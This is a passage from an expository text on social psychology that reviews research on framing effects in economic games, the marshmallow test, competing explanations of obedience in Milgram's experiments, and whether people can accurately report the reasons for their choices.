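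The dispute over meaning therefore ended in a stalemate, but the simplest averaging model failed when tested. If every trait has the same weight, replacing a bad trait with a good one should improve the impression by the same amount whatever the other trait is. Anderson's 1968 review found that the model fitted well, apart from small discrepancies he could not explain. Birnbaum (1974) pointed to newer studies with much larger ones. According to Mellers, Richardson and Birnbaum (1992), the explanation that had received most attention was that people weigh unfavourable information more heavily than favourable or neutral information. So psychologists could keep averaging if they gave up equal weights. A follower of Asch could say instead that learning of one cruel act changes what a person's kind acts seem to mean. Overall ratings fit both accounts, and asking people about single traits does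 not help much, because by then they have already formed an impression.

### The name of the game

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 40 cents if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 80 cents and the other loses 20. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

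In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students play a game of this kind. They told some students that it was the Wall Street Game and others that it was the Community Game, and changed nothing else. According to Ross, Lepper and Ward, in *History of Social Psychology*, the students played seven rounds, and about one third cooperated in the Wall Street Game and two thirds in the Community Game. The difference appeared from the first round, before anyone could react to the other player's moves.

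The researchers also tested whether a player's reputation would predict their choices. Advisers in the students' halls of residence had named those they thought most likely to cooperate and those most likely to defect. In a second experiment, with Israeli pilots, instructors made these judgements. Reputation did not distinguish cooperators from defectors in either experiment. People who tried to predict the results also greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name.

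Because the experimenters assigned the name, we can be fairly confident that it caused the difference. They inferred that it worked by changing how players understood the game. Ross and colleagues treat the experiment as an example of a general rule, that people respond to a situation as they interpret it. They also ask how participants interpreted several famous experiments, including Milgram's on obedience. But the name could have worked in at least three ways. It might have made players want to be good neighbours, led them to expect cooperation from the other player, or given them a clue to what the experimenter hoped to see, as the names of famous authors may have done for Sherif's students.

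### Wanting to cooperate or expecting others to

In *Social framing effects* (2012), the economists Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues tried to separate what people want to do from what they expect others to do. They first found more cooperation in a Community Game than in a Stock Market Game, as they expected from the work of Liberman's team. Then they changed the rules so that only one of the two players controlled her own action. The word "community" should still affect her if it makes people want to cooperate, but not if it only changes what she expects the other player to choose, because the other player has no choice to make. Under the new rules, the difference between the two names disappeared.

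The effect of the name also disappeared when the players moved one after the other. Someone who already knows what the other player has done doesn't need a name to help her predict it. These results count against the idea that players were trying to please the experimenter, since an effect of that motive should have survived both changes. *Do People Care about Social Context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) reports similar evidence from the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum and the other receives a share. Changing the label made no difference to how people divided the sum.

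Economists tend to treat preferences and beliefs as competing explanations of this result, and to conclude that beliefs explain it. This is consistent with a meaning-based explanation, because how a person construes a situation includes what she takes others to be doing. A player who cooperates in the Community Game because she thinks the other player will cooperate has a reason anyone can understand, and she doesn't follow it mechanically, since she drops it when it no longer applies. The result does rule out the idea that a friendly name brings out friendlier motives, at least among these players.

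Later experiments have not always found the same effect from the names. In *Social framing and cooperation* (Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2014), 188 people in Zurich played a public-goods game in groups of four. Each player had 20 points to keep or put into a common account. The experimenters multiplied the account by 1.6 and shared it equally, so a player got back only 0.4 of a point for each point contributed. They called it the Community Game, the Wall Street Game, the Environment Game or simply the Game. Players had to type the name into the computer, so they must have noticed it.

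When they played once, the game's name made no reliable difference. Average contributions ranged from 10.7 to 11.7 points, and players in the Wall Street Game even expected more from one another than players in the Community Game did. When they played ten more rounds in changing groups, contributions were again similar in the first round, but then fell by 55% in the Wall Street Game and by 30% in the Community Game. Over the ten rounds, players contributed an average of 7.7 points in the Wall Street Game and 11.2 in the Community Game.

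Players may have seen the same disappointing contribution as a sign of what was to come in the Wall Street Game, but as a lapse in the Community Game. The experimenters did not test this. Alternatively, a few selfish players could have lowered everyone's contributions in their session, whatever the game's name was, because players in a session kept meeting one another in new groups and there were only two sessions for each name.

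The Zurich study also measured how much players cared about others by having them make 15 choices about dividing money with a stranger. In the Community Game, this measure correlated at 0.66 with what people contributed when they played once. In the Wall Street Game, the correlation was only 0.21. So Liberman's experiment doesn't show that character has no effect on how people play. Acquaintances may be bad at judging this part of a person's character, or they may mostly see the person in settings where it doesn't show. Character may also have more influence under some names for the game than others, though that comparison rests on fewer than 50 people per name.

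Other studies have reversed the result. Bernold and colleagues list two: in one, people contributed less under a Community name than under a Stock Exchange name, and in the other, Community did worse than a neutral name. The second study suggests that "community" had unpleasant associations for its German participants. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), which used a repeated game with leaders and followers, also reports higher contributions under the Wall Street name. The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them.

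These results are easier to understand if the name's effect depends on what it means to the players, since a name that simply triggered cooperation should have done so in most places. But researchers can also defend this theory against any result by citing local associations, as with the excuses for reasoning errors that Stanovich listed. To avoid this, they would have to ask similar people what the name suggests to them, predict the effect from their answers, and only then run the game. Several of these studies did part of this by measuring players' expectations.

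### Games that resembled something at home

When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger explained the rules of a public-goods game to the Orma, a mostly cattle-herding people in Kenya, they called it the harambee game. Harambee is the Kenyan custom of collecting contributions from households to build something such as a school. On average, the Orma contributed 58% of their money in the game.

Ensminger's study was part of a project in 15 small-scale societies, which Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001) described in *In Search of Homo Economicus*. Most of the researchers used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous second player. If the second player refuses the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but students in industrialised countries often refuse offers below 20%. They usually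 offer between 40% and 50%. In the 15 societies, average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never refused an offer, however low.

The strangest results came from the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, where players often offered more than half the money and other players often turned these offers down. The researchers pointed to local gift-giving customs. Accepting a large gift, even an unrequested one, lowers a person's standing and puts them in debt to the giver, who can ask for repayment at an awkward time. If players saw a generous offer as this kind of gift, it made sense to refuse it.

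The researchers in this project gave much the same game to different peoples and inferred from each people's customs why they had played as they did, without manipulating what the game meant. The Orma provide somewhat better evidence than the others because they made the comparison with the harambee themselves, but we do not know how much they would have contributed if it had not occurred to them. The researchers also looked for general causes, and found that average offers were higher in societies where people bought and sold more in markets and where making a living depended more on cooperating with people outside the family. Those patterns help explain why societies differ, but not why someone would refuse a generous offer.

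The gift explanation is also puzzling, because the players were anonymous and nobody could have asked for repayment. Perhaps the Au and the Gnau did not believe in the anonymity, or perhaps they were so used to being wary of large gifts that they refused without thinking about repayment. In the second case, they were using a heuristic, treating an unfamiliar game as they would a large gift. A psychologist who looks for causes could accept that custom explains the refusals, but would still want to know whether the players acted on a belief about debt or on a habit that the game triggered.

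In *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game* (2007), the anthropologist Lee Cronk varied what a game meant to its players. In the trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter increases the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Fifty pairs of Maasai in Kenya played it. Cronk described it to half of the pairs as a game of *osotua*, a Maasai relationship in which people give to each other when there is a need. Players who heard this description sent less money and expected less back. An *osotua* gift should meet a need and no more, so a large transfer would be out of place. The result is hard to explain as friendly words putting people in a generous mood.

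### Waiting for a second marshmallow

In the marshmallow test, which the psychologist Walter Mischel developed at Stanford, an adult leaves a young child alone with a treat. The child can eat it at once, or get two by waiting until the adult returns. Psychologists have usually treated how long children wait as a measure of self-control. On that view, a child who wants two marshmallows but eats the first has given in to a tendency to overvalue what is available now.

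Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, changed what the children knew about the adult. Before the test, each of 28 children, aged from three and a half to nearly six, did an art project. A researcher gave the child some worn crayons and promised to bring better ones, and later did the same with stickers. For half the children, she kept both promises. For the others, she came back each time and apologised that there was nothing better. In the marshmallow test that followed, children whose researcher had kept her promises waited about 12 minutes on average, and nine of the 14 lasted the full 15 minutes. The other children waited about three minutes on average, and only one of the 14 lasted the full 15.

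A child who waits faces up to fifteen minutes of boredom and temptation, and gets a second marshmallow only if the adult keeps her word. The less likely that seems, the less sense it makes to wait. The researchers varied how the adult behaved and inferred that this changed what the children expected. With only 14 children in each group, the experiment provides good evidence of a difference but a poor estimate of its size. The children's mood or willingness to cooperate could also explain the result. After two disappointments, they may have been upset or less inclined to do what the adult wanted, and a child in a bad mood may eat a sweet without considering whether the adult will bring another.

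A later study makes this less likely. In *Trust matters* (Michaelson and Munakata, 2016), preschool children watched an adult deal with someone else, so the children were not disappointed themselves. Those who saw the adult behave in an untrustworthy way were less willing to wait for a larger treat. The obvious explanation for both studies is that children wait longer for people they trust, though watching someone behave badly might still unsettle a child.

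A psychologist who explains behaviour by causes can accept this. The adult's broken promises lower the child's expectation of a second marshmallow, and that shortens the wait. But the psychologist then has to be careful about calling a short wait a failure of self-control. Neither study shows that trust explains why some children wait longer than others in the ordinary test, where the adult has not broken any promises. Children may bring different expectations from home, but they may also differ in self-control, and a child who fully trusts the adult still has to resist the marshmallow.

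Custom may affect waiting too. In *Cultures Crossing* (Yanaoka and colleagues, 2022), children in Japan waited longer for food than for a wrapped present, while children in the United States waited longer for the present. The researchers attributed this to habit, since Japanese children are used to waiting until everyone has been served before they eat, and American children are used to waiting to open presents. The experimenters could choose whether a child got food or a present, but not the child's habits. We can't tell from the waiting times whether the children saw waiting as polite or were just doing what they did every day at home.

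## Why did people obey in Milgram's experiments?

In the early 1960s the American psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger electric shocks that appeared to become dangerous, and in the best-known versions of the experiment most of them did. The shocks were fake, but Milgram took care to make them look real. He attributed the result to a tendency to obey authority. Others think carrying on made sense to the volunteers because they saw themselves as helping with important research. Milgram ran more than twenty versions and kept his recordings and notes, so psychologists can still test both explanations on his data.

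### What the volunteers did

Milgram (1963) describes the first version in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*. Forty men from the New Haven area volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory at Yale University. Each met a second volunteer, who was really an accountant working for Milgram. A rigged draw always made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner", whom the experimenter strapped into a chair in the next room. The teacher was told to test the learner on word pairs and give him a shock for each mistake, moving up one switch every time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two were marked only "XXX".

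At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. After 315 volts the learner pounded again, and then the teacher heard nothing more from him. If a teacher was reluctant, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, or prods, in order:

1. "Please continue."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
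4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Fourteen men stopped between 300 and 375 volts, and the other 26 went on to 450. Psychology students who had read a description of the experiment expected about one person in a hundred to go that far. Many of the men sweated, trembled or laughed uncontrollably. An observer watched one businessman push his fist into his forehead and mutter "Oh God, let's stop it", then obey to the end.

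The result depended heavily on the arrangements. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6% had gone to 450 volts. These are some of the counts:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches | 37 of 40 |
| Learner only pounded on the wall (the 1963 study) | 26 of 40 |
| Learner protested aloud from the next room | 25 of 40 |
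| Learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher held the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter left the teacher to carry on alone | 9 of 40 |
| Learner was the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other teachers, both actors, refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Teacher chose the strength of each shock | 1 of 40 |

In another version, the experimenter told the teacher to stop while the learner asked him to go on. All 20 teachers stopped.

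### A tendency to obey

In 1963 Milgram traced the men's distress to a conflict between two deeply ingrained dispositions, one against harming people and one towards obeying legitimate authorities. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974) he added a mechanism, arguing that a person under authority can enter an "agentic state", in which he no longer feels responsible for his actions and sees himself as "an instrument carrying out the wishes of others". This is a bias explanation. Whatever participants think the orders are for, the tendency to obey makes them depart from a norm they themselves hold, that it is wrong to hurt someone against his will.

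The 1963 article also begins to explain obedience by what the situation meant to participants. Milgram pointed out that they thought the research was worthwhile, that the learner seemed to have volunteered, and that stopping would break their promise to help. While the learner kept answering, they could also believe he was still willing.

There is some modern evidence that orders change how acting feels. Psychologists sometimes measure a person's sense of control by how much time seems to pass between an action and its result, since the gap seems longer to people who feel less in control. Akyüz, Marien and colleagues (2024), in *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action*, found that the gap seemed longer to people acting under orders, as an earlier experiment had. But feeling less in control could be a result of obeying rather than a cause of it.

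Milgram's own figures on responsibility give his theory little support. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) describes how he asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the learner, the experimenter and themselves. Those who had refused to go on mostly blamed themselves. Those who had obeyed put only slightly more on the experimenter than on themselves, although people in an agentic state should have put most of it on him. Grzyb and Dolinski defend the theory by arguing that people may blame themselves afterwards for something they did not feel responsible for at the time. That may be true, but if so, the participants' answers cannot support the theory either.

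A more serious problem is that obedient participants remained concerned about the learner. Some stressed the right answer when reading it out, kept the shocks as short as they could, or begged the experimenter to check on him. Someone merely carrying out another person's wishes would have no reason to cheat for the learner.

### Helping science

The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher call their explanation engaged followership. Haslam and Reicher (2012) argue in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* that participants listened to both the experimenter and the learner and went along with the one they identified with more. Those who saw themselves as the experimenter's partners in a worthwhile scientific project carried on, despite their distress, because they thought it was right. One participant later wrote to Milgram, "I am happy to have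 been of service".

To test this, Reicher, Haslam and Joanne Smith gave social psychologists and students Milgram's descriptions of 15 versions of the experiment. These judges estimated how much each version would lead someone to identify with the experimenter and his science, and with the learner and the ordinary community he came from. Obedience was higher in versions where the judges expected more identification with the experimenter, and lower where they expected more with the learner. Both correlations were strong. But nobody had asked Milgram's participants the same questions, and the social psychologists may have known how some versions turned out. The judges may also have been responding to anything that made a version easier or harder on the learner.

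Grzyb and Dolinski point to an awkward case in the same ratings. In a version that Milgram adopted as his new baseline, the learner mentions heart trouble and later complains about it. The experts expected participants to identify more with this learner than with the experimenter, yet 26 of 40 participants went to 450 volts. Haslam and Reicher could answer that a correlation across 15 versions allows for exceptions, and that equal ratings on the two scales need not mean that the learner and the experimenter influenced participants equally. Still, this version most needs explaining, and the theory, taken literally, predicts that most people would have refused.

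The prods are better evidence. The fourth is the only clear order, and participants almost always refused when they heard it. If people tended to follow orders, it should have been the most effective. But people who heard it had already resisted three others, so they may have been about to refuse anyway. *Questioning authority*, by Haslam, Reicher and Birney, cites an experiment they ran to separate these explanations by giving different participants different prods. "The experiment requires that you continue" worked best, and the order worked worst.

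That experiment replaced the shocks with an online task in which participants chose insulting words to describe groups of people in photographs. Grzyb and Dolinski object that nobody was harmed and no authority figure put real pressure on the participants. They also suggest that a polite request from a professor can sound like a command, and that Milgram's fourth prod provoked people by contradicting a promise that they could withdraw at any time. In the procedure Milgram published in 1963, though, participants were promised only that they could keep their payment whatever happened. Participants in a digital restaging, who also heard the prods in order, often answered that they did have a choice, which suggests that they resented simply being told they had none.

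*Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) describes an attempt to recreate Milgram's full experiment without harming anyone. A film director helped 14 professional actors develop characters who had volunteered for a psychology study, without telling the actors what would happen in it. Each actor then went through one of five versions of the experiment in a copy of Milgram's laboratory. All of them went past 150 volts, and their highest shocks averaged about 300. Ten heard the fourth prod, and nine of them stopped at once.

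The actors later rated how much they had identified with each man. Those who had identified more with the experimenter than with the learner tended to give stronger shocks, with a correlation of 0.56. Most of this relationship came from identification with the learner, which had a correlation of −0.59 with the strongest shock. Identification with the experimenter and his science had a correlation of only 0.36, which could easily be chance in so small a group. So the study supports the unsurprising idea that sympathy for a victim makes people stop, but gives much weaker support to the idea that commitment to science makes them continue. Because the actors gave their ratings after the experiment, their choice to stop or continue may also have affected the ratings.

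### Does it have to be science?

If people continued in order to help science, they should go further for research that seems more scientific. Birney, Reicher and colleagues tested this in *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), using the photograph task. The photographs began with the Ku Klux Klan and ended with a family walking in a park, so the insults became harder to justify. Some participants thought they were helping neuroscientists, and others social scientists.

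Among 198 postgraduates, the neuroscience group described an average of 22.8 of the 30 pictures and the social science group 18.1. In a second study the averages were 27.5 and 25.8, but that gap appeared only after the researchers left out 124 of the 520 participants, whose comments did not clearly show they had understood the task. In a third study, with 382 people, the groups did not differ. The researchers suggest that the pandemic had raised the standing of social science by then, and participants did rate the two fields as equally important. But they still rated neuroscience as the "harder" science, which was the contrast the first two studies had relied on.

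A fourth study, of 306 people, dropped the labels and asked participants how scientific the research had seemed. People who found it more scientific trusted the researchers more and were happier to have taken part, and people with those attitudes described more pictures. But the correlation between how scientific the study seemed and how many pictures a person described was 0.01. If the standing of the science matters in this task, its effect is small and hard to detect.

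When Milgram moved the heart-trouble version from Yale to a shabby office in the industrial city of Bridgeport, 19 of 40 people obeyed instead of 26. This drop seems to support Haslam and Reicher, but 20 of 40 obeyed when he stayed at Yale and changed only the actors. Nick Haslam and colleagues also found no sign that the setting mattered when they pooled the 21 versions.

In a recent experiment by Grzyb, Dolinski and others, some participants thought the memory study was a commercial marketing test, and they obeyed as often as those who thought it was science. This is hard to explain if people hurt the learner for the sake of science. A defender of that explanation could say that participants identified with the company's aims instead, but would then need a way to predict which causes people will hurt someone for.

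### The trouble with walking out

Milgram noticed that participants dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off. Nestar Russell and R. Künstler build a different explanation on this, arguing that people carry on largely because they fear a face-to-face confrontation with the experimenter. Künstler found that, on average, 11.25% of participants went to the end in versions where they could stop without starting such a confrontation, compared with 54.61% in versions where they could not.

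These versions differed in other ways too. When the experimenter left the room, for example, the teacher could stop without a confrontation, but he was also separated from the person whose authority or project was supposed to motivate him. Fear of confrontation also cannot explain why 25 of 40 teachers obeyed when the learner was next door but only 12 did when they had to hold his hand to the shock plate, since the same experimenter was present both times. In Birney's online studies, participants could leave by clicking a button, yet more than 60% finished in each of the three studies that paid them. But they were insulting photographs, a much smaller wrong than shocking someone, so few of them may have felt any need to stop.

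Fear of confrontation does not fit neatly into either kind of explanation. Not wanting to insult someone is a reason anyone can understand. But a man might think it a terrible reason for hurting a stranger and still be unable to stand up and leave. He would then be acting, as Davidson described, on a reason other than the one he thinks best.

Grzyb and Dolinski hold that participants were torn between not wanting to hurt the learner and not wanting to disappoint the experimenter. They argue that Milgram's "teachers" were really examiners, who could regard the learner's mistakes as his own fault. In their own experiment, they tried to make participants more reluctant to hurt the learner by having 40 of them spend about eight minutes teaching him pairs of syllables before testing him. Another 40 tested a learner who had studied alone. They ended the session at 150 volts for ethical reasons.

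Nine of those who had taught the learner (22.5%) refused to reach that point, against four of those who had not (10%). The difference was not statistically significant, and a second analysis slightly favoured there being no difference. Those who had taught the learner needed more prods from the experimenter, and that difference was statistically significant. Grzyb and Dolinski think that teaching made people feel responsible for the learner's mistakes, but they did not measure this, and the participants may instead have grown to like him. The researchers accept that engaged followership could predict either result, because teaching might bring people closer to the learner or involve them more in the research.

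### Who believed the shocks were real?

Anyone who thought the learner was unharmed had little reason to stop. Milgram reported in 1963 that, with few exceptions, participants were convinced the shocks were real. On average, they rated the learner's pain from the last shocks at 13.42 on a 14-point scale.

*Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, by Gina Perry, Augustine Brannigan and colleagues, uses an unpublished analysis from Milgram's archive by his assistant Taketo Murata. It compares participants who fully believed they were causing pain with those who did not. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, the believers gave weaker shocks on average. According to PsyPost, Perry concluded that participants made commonsense judgements about a scene that some found more convincing than others.

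If she is right, the famous percentages overstate how readily people will harm someone they believe is suffering. But researchers could ask about belief only after the session, because asking sooner would have revealed the deception. By then, a man who had gone to 450 volts had a strong motive to remember having doubts. The participants' visible distress doesn't settle whether they believed the learner was suffering either, because people reacted in much the same way when Mel Slater and colleagues ran the experiment in virtual reality with a computer-generated learner.

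The recordings also include interviews held immediately after the sessions. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied 91 of them, 46 with participants who had obeyed to the end. Jarrett (2017) reports in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* that 72% of the obedient group said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed. Just under 60% said they had been following instructions, and fewer than a quarter mentioned the importance of the experiment. Only six of the 91 people used the word "science" or "scientific".

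This conflicts with the grateful letters that Haslam and Reicher quote, but those came after Milgram had explained the study and praised participants for their contribution. The interviews are closer to the event, though reasons given afterwards can mislead, partly because people who have just hurt someone may want to say that it was harmless. Not everyone in the 72% was claiming to have seen through the trick. One man who said, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me", was trusting the experimenter to know what was safe.

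### Which findings separate the accounts?

Most of the differences between versions can be explained in more than one way. When the experimenter left the room, he lost authority, participants felt less connected to his project, and stopping became less awkward. When two other teachers refused to continue, they weakened the experimenter's authority, but they also gave the participant someone else to side with and made refusal less embarrassing. When participants chose the shocks themselves, almost none gave the highest one, which rules out cruelty as the explanation but none of the others.

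Participants secretly helped the learner and refused when the experimenter told them they had no choice, which counts against a simple tendency to carry out orders. The marketing study, the interviews and the failed neuroscience replication count against devotion to science as the main reason. The effect of holding the learner's hand shows that fear of making a scene does not explain obedience by itself. Nick Haslam and colleagues found that features on the experimenter's side and on the learner's side predicted obedience about equally well, so an explanation needs to cover both.

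Trust in the experimenter's judgement fits more of this evidence than devotion to his cause. Trust would lead people to obey in a marketing test as readily as in a scientific study, and it would weaken when he left the room or when two experimenters disagreed, as they did in a version where only 4 of 20 people went to the end. This is a meaning-based explanation, since pressing the next switch makes some sense to a person who believes that someone competent is watching over the learner. But it does not explain why so many people kept believing this after the learner had pounded on the wall and fallen silent. A general tendency to defer to whoever is in charge might explain that, if researchers could measure it separately from obedience.

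## Can people be trusted to know why they acted?

Most of what the sister knows about Maria's reasons comes from Maria. If Maria is wrong about why she keeps the shop open, the sister's explanation is wrong too, however well it makes sense of the decision. Davidson allowed that people can be honestly mistaken about which of their reasons led them to act, and Milgram's participants may have been mistaken in the same way in their interviews. Some psychologists have gone further and argued that people have no special knowledge of why they act.

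### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study presented to passers-by as a consumer survey. They asked 52 people which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but the share of people choosing each one rose from left to right (12%, 17%, 31% and 40%). Nobody gave position as a reason. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti (2017) reports in *Stranger than Fiction* that people cited features such as softness or colour. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

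Psychologists call this confabulation, or sincerely giving a reason that did not lead to the act. Nisbett and Wilson thought people confabulate because they use a heuristic, asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to such a choice instead of remembering how they decided. People might say they like a pair of stockings for its softness rather than its place on a table, because only softness seems a plausible reason. On this account, people are right about themselves only when the real cause happens to be plausible, and a stranger could guess it just as well.

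Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested whether people know what influences their judgments. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters varied five facts, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't seen a file, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgments of an applicant. For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects. For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. For all four traits, the outsiders' guesses were about as accurate as the women's reports.

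The result is striking, but each correlation compares only five facts, so one odd answer could change it a lot. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the data in 1978. They objected to the statistical tests and found clear evidence that the women had some access to what had influenced them.

### Explaining a choice one never made

Another limit of the stocking study is that about a quarter of people would have picked the right-hand pair even if position had no effect, so nobody can say which people position influenced. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals confabulating. An experimenter showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials he then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to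 explain the choice while looking at it. On three of the 15 trials he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps that people only later claimed to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. People missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as swaps between similar ones. They did better when they could look for as long as they liked, but still missed most swaps. The researchers called this choice blindness.

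Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations for swapped choices as long, as detailed and as confident as the rest. Some participants praised a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had really chosen, praising a nice smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn.

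Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swaps but were too polite to object. According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers have replicated the effect with consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms, as well as faces. In one version, people tasted two jams or smelled two teas, then explained their preference while sampling the one they had rejected. They noticed no more than half of the swaps, even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

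People can give a fluent, sincere explanation that has nothing to do with how they chose. How often they do so outside the laboratory is less clear, because the outcomes of people's decisions are rarely changed secretly in everyday life.

### Were the tests fair?

Nisbett and Wilson say they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong about why they acted, which is a poor way to learn how often people are wrong. They reply that they were bad at finding such situations, because most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected not to matter did. This is a fair point about their ability to predict, but the influences they tested were mostly things like position or background noise, which few people would count as a reason for anything.

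Some of the questions also encouraged wrong answers. In one study, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise made no difference to their ratings, yet 55% said it had lowered at least one. But the experimenter had just apologised for the conditions and asked them to mark which ratings had been affected, which Nisbett and Wilson admit may have prompted people to report an influence. They also admit that people who denied an effect of position may have been trying not to look silly.

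Newell and Shanks make the fullest case against claims of unconscious influence in their 2014 review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*. A researcher who makes such a claim has to show that people were unaware of the influence, and Newell and Shanks set four standards for the questions used to test this. The questions should be free of pressures that distort the answers, such as the wish to look good. They should also be about whatever actually drove the choice, come during the decision or straight after it, and give people the same cues they had when deciding.

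By these standards, Newell and Shanks argue, the interviewers asked about the wrong thing. People usually inspect a row of goods from left to right, comparing each item with the one before. If they switch to the new item whenever it seems no worse, they will tend to choose the last of several identical pairs of stockings. A shopper who follows this rule is choosing by comparing quality, and is telling the truth when she says so. Position matters only because it determines the order in which she looks. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, where it would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

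This is a good explanation of why the right-hand pairs did well. But if everyone had followed the rule exactly, they would all have chosen the last pair, and only 40% did. The rule fits better if people also imagined small differences between the pairs, which would sometimes make them stick with an earlier one. Nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the stockings this way, so the explanation is a guess, like Nisbett and Wilson's.

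*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related complaint, arguing that sceptics have confused the process of deciding, which introspection can reveal, with the causes of that process, which it was never supposed to reveal. This may defend introspection against the sceptics, but it helps the sister less. If Davidson is right, the sister's explanation requires the promise to be a cause of Maria's staying open, so it isn't enough that Maria can accurately describe what went through her mind.

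Newell and Shanks also reviewed research on experts. When 13 stockbrokers rated how much each piece of information mattered to their picks, their ratings correlated at only 0.34 with the weights inferred statistically from those picks. But people may know how they decide and still be poor at putting it into numbers. In a study of family doctors, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts showing how different doctors had weighed the facts about imaginary patients, and picked the three most like their own approach. Ten months after making the decisions, 48% included their own chart, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

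Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influence on decisions in the areas they examined. In a commentary on the review, Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor questions have weakened much of the evidence, but think the review understates the evidence that remains. They add that, given how the mind is organised, what guides a choice will probably sometimes differ from what the person can report about it.

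### How well people know what they weighed

If the older studies asked badly, a better one should ask people about the considerations they had in front of them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table listed nine features of each home, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards people rated how much each feature had mattered to them. Separately, the researchers estimated how much each feature had mattered by finding the weights that best reproduced the person's choices.

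For each person, the researchers then calculated how closely the reported weights matched the estimated ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which made their task easier because they only had to name it. Without the people who relied on a single feature, the averages in the three studies were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

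People were less accurate in describing their method. The researchers asked whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as going by one feature alone or giving equal weight to every feature they considered. Between 35% and 47% gave a fully correct answer, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

The study also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, and gave the outsiders advantages. Each observer saw all of one person's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights more accurately. The people who had made the choices got no such bonus and still did better, with correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. They may have been drawing on general knowledge of their own tastes instead of recalling how they decided. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people with more experience of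 choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

The result surprised specialists. The researchers described the experiment on homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

However, accuracy was easier in the experiment than it is in everyday life. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, and the list of features they rated afterwards contained the right answer. The list included nothing like the position of the stockings. The experiment also doesn't show how accurate people would be when some answers are embarrassing, as they might be for an employer explaining a hiring decision.

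*Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of parents choosing schools, found much worse results. In one of its experiments, the importance that parents gave to each feature of a school had an average correlation of only 0.39 with the weight inferred from their choices. But this figure isn't directly comparable with Morris's. It compares different parents' ratings of the same feature, so it falls if one parent's "very important" is another's "fairly important". Morris's correlations avoid this problem because they compare one person's ratings of different features. Another result from the school study is easier to interpret. If the parents had chosen by the weights they stated, about 16% of their choices would have been different, which is a lot, though most would have stayed the same.

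### A wrong account and a missing reason

Some people conclude from experiments like these that human beings act for no reason and make one up afterwards. This goes further than saying that people misreport their reasons, since someone who misreports may have acted for a reason and named the wrong one.

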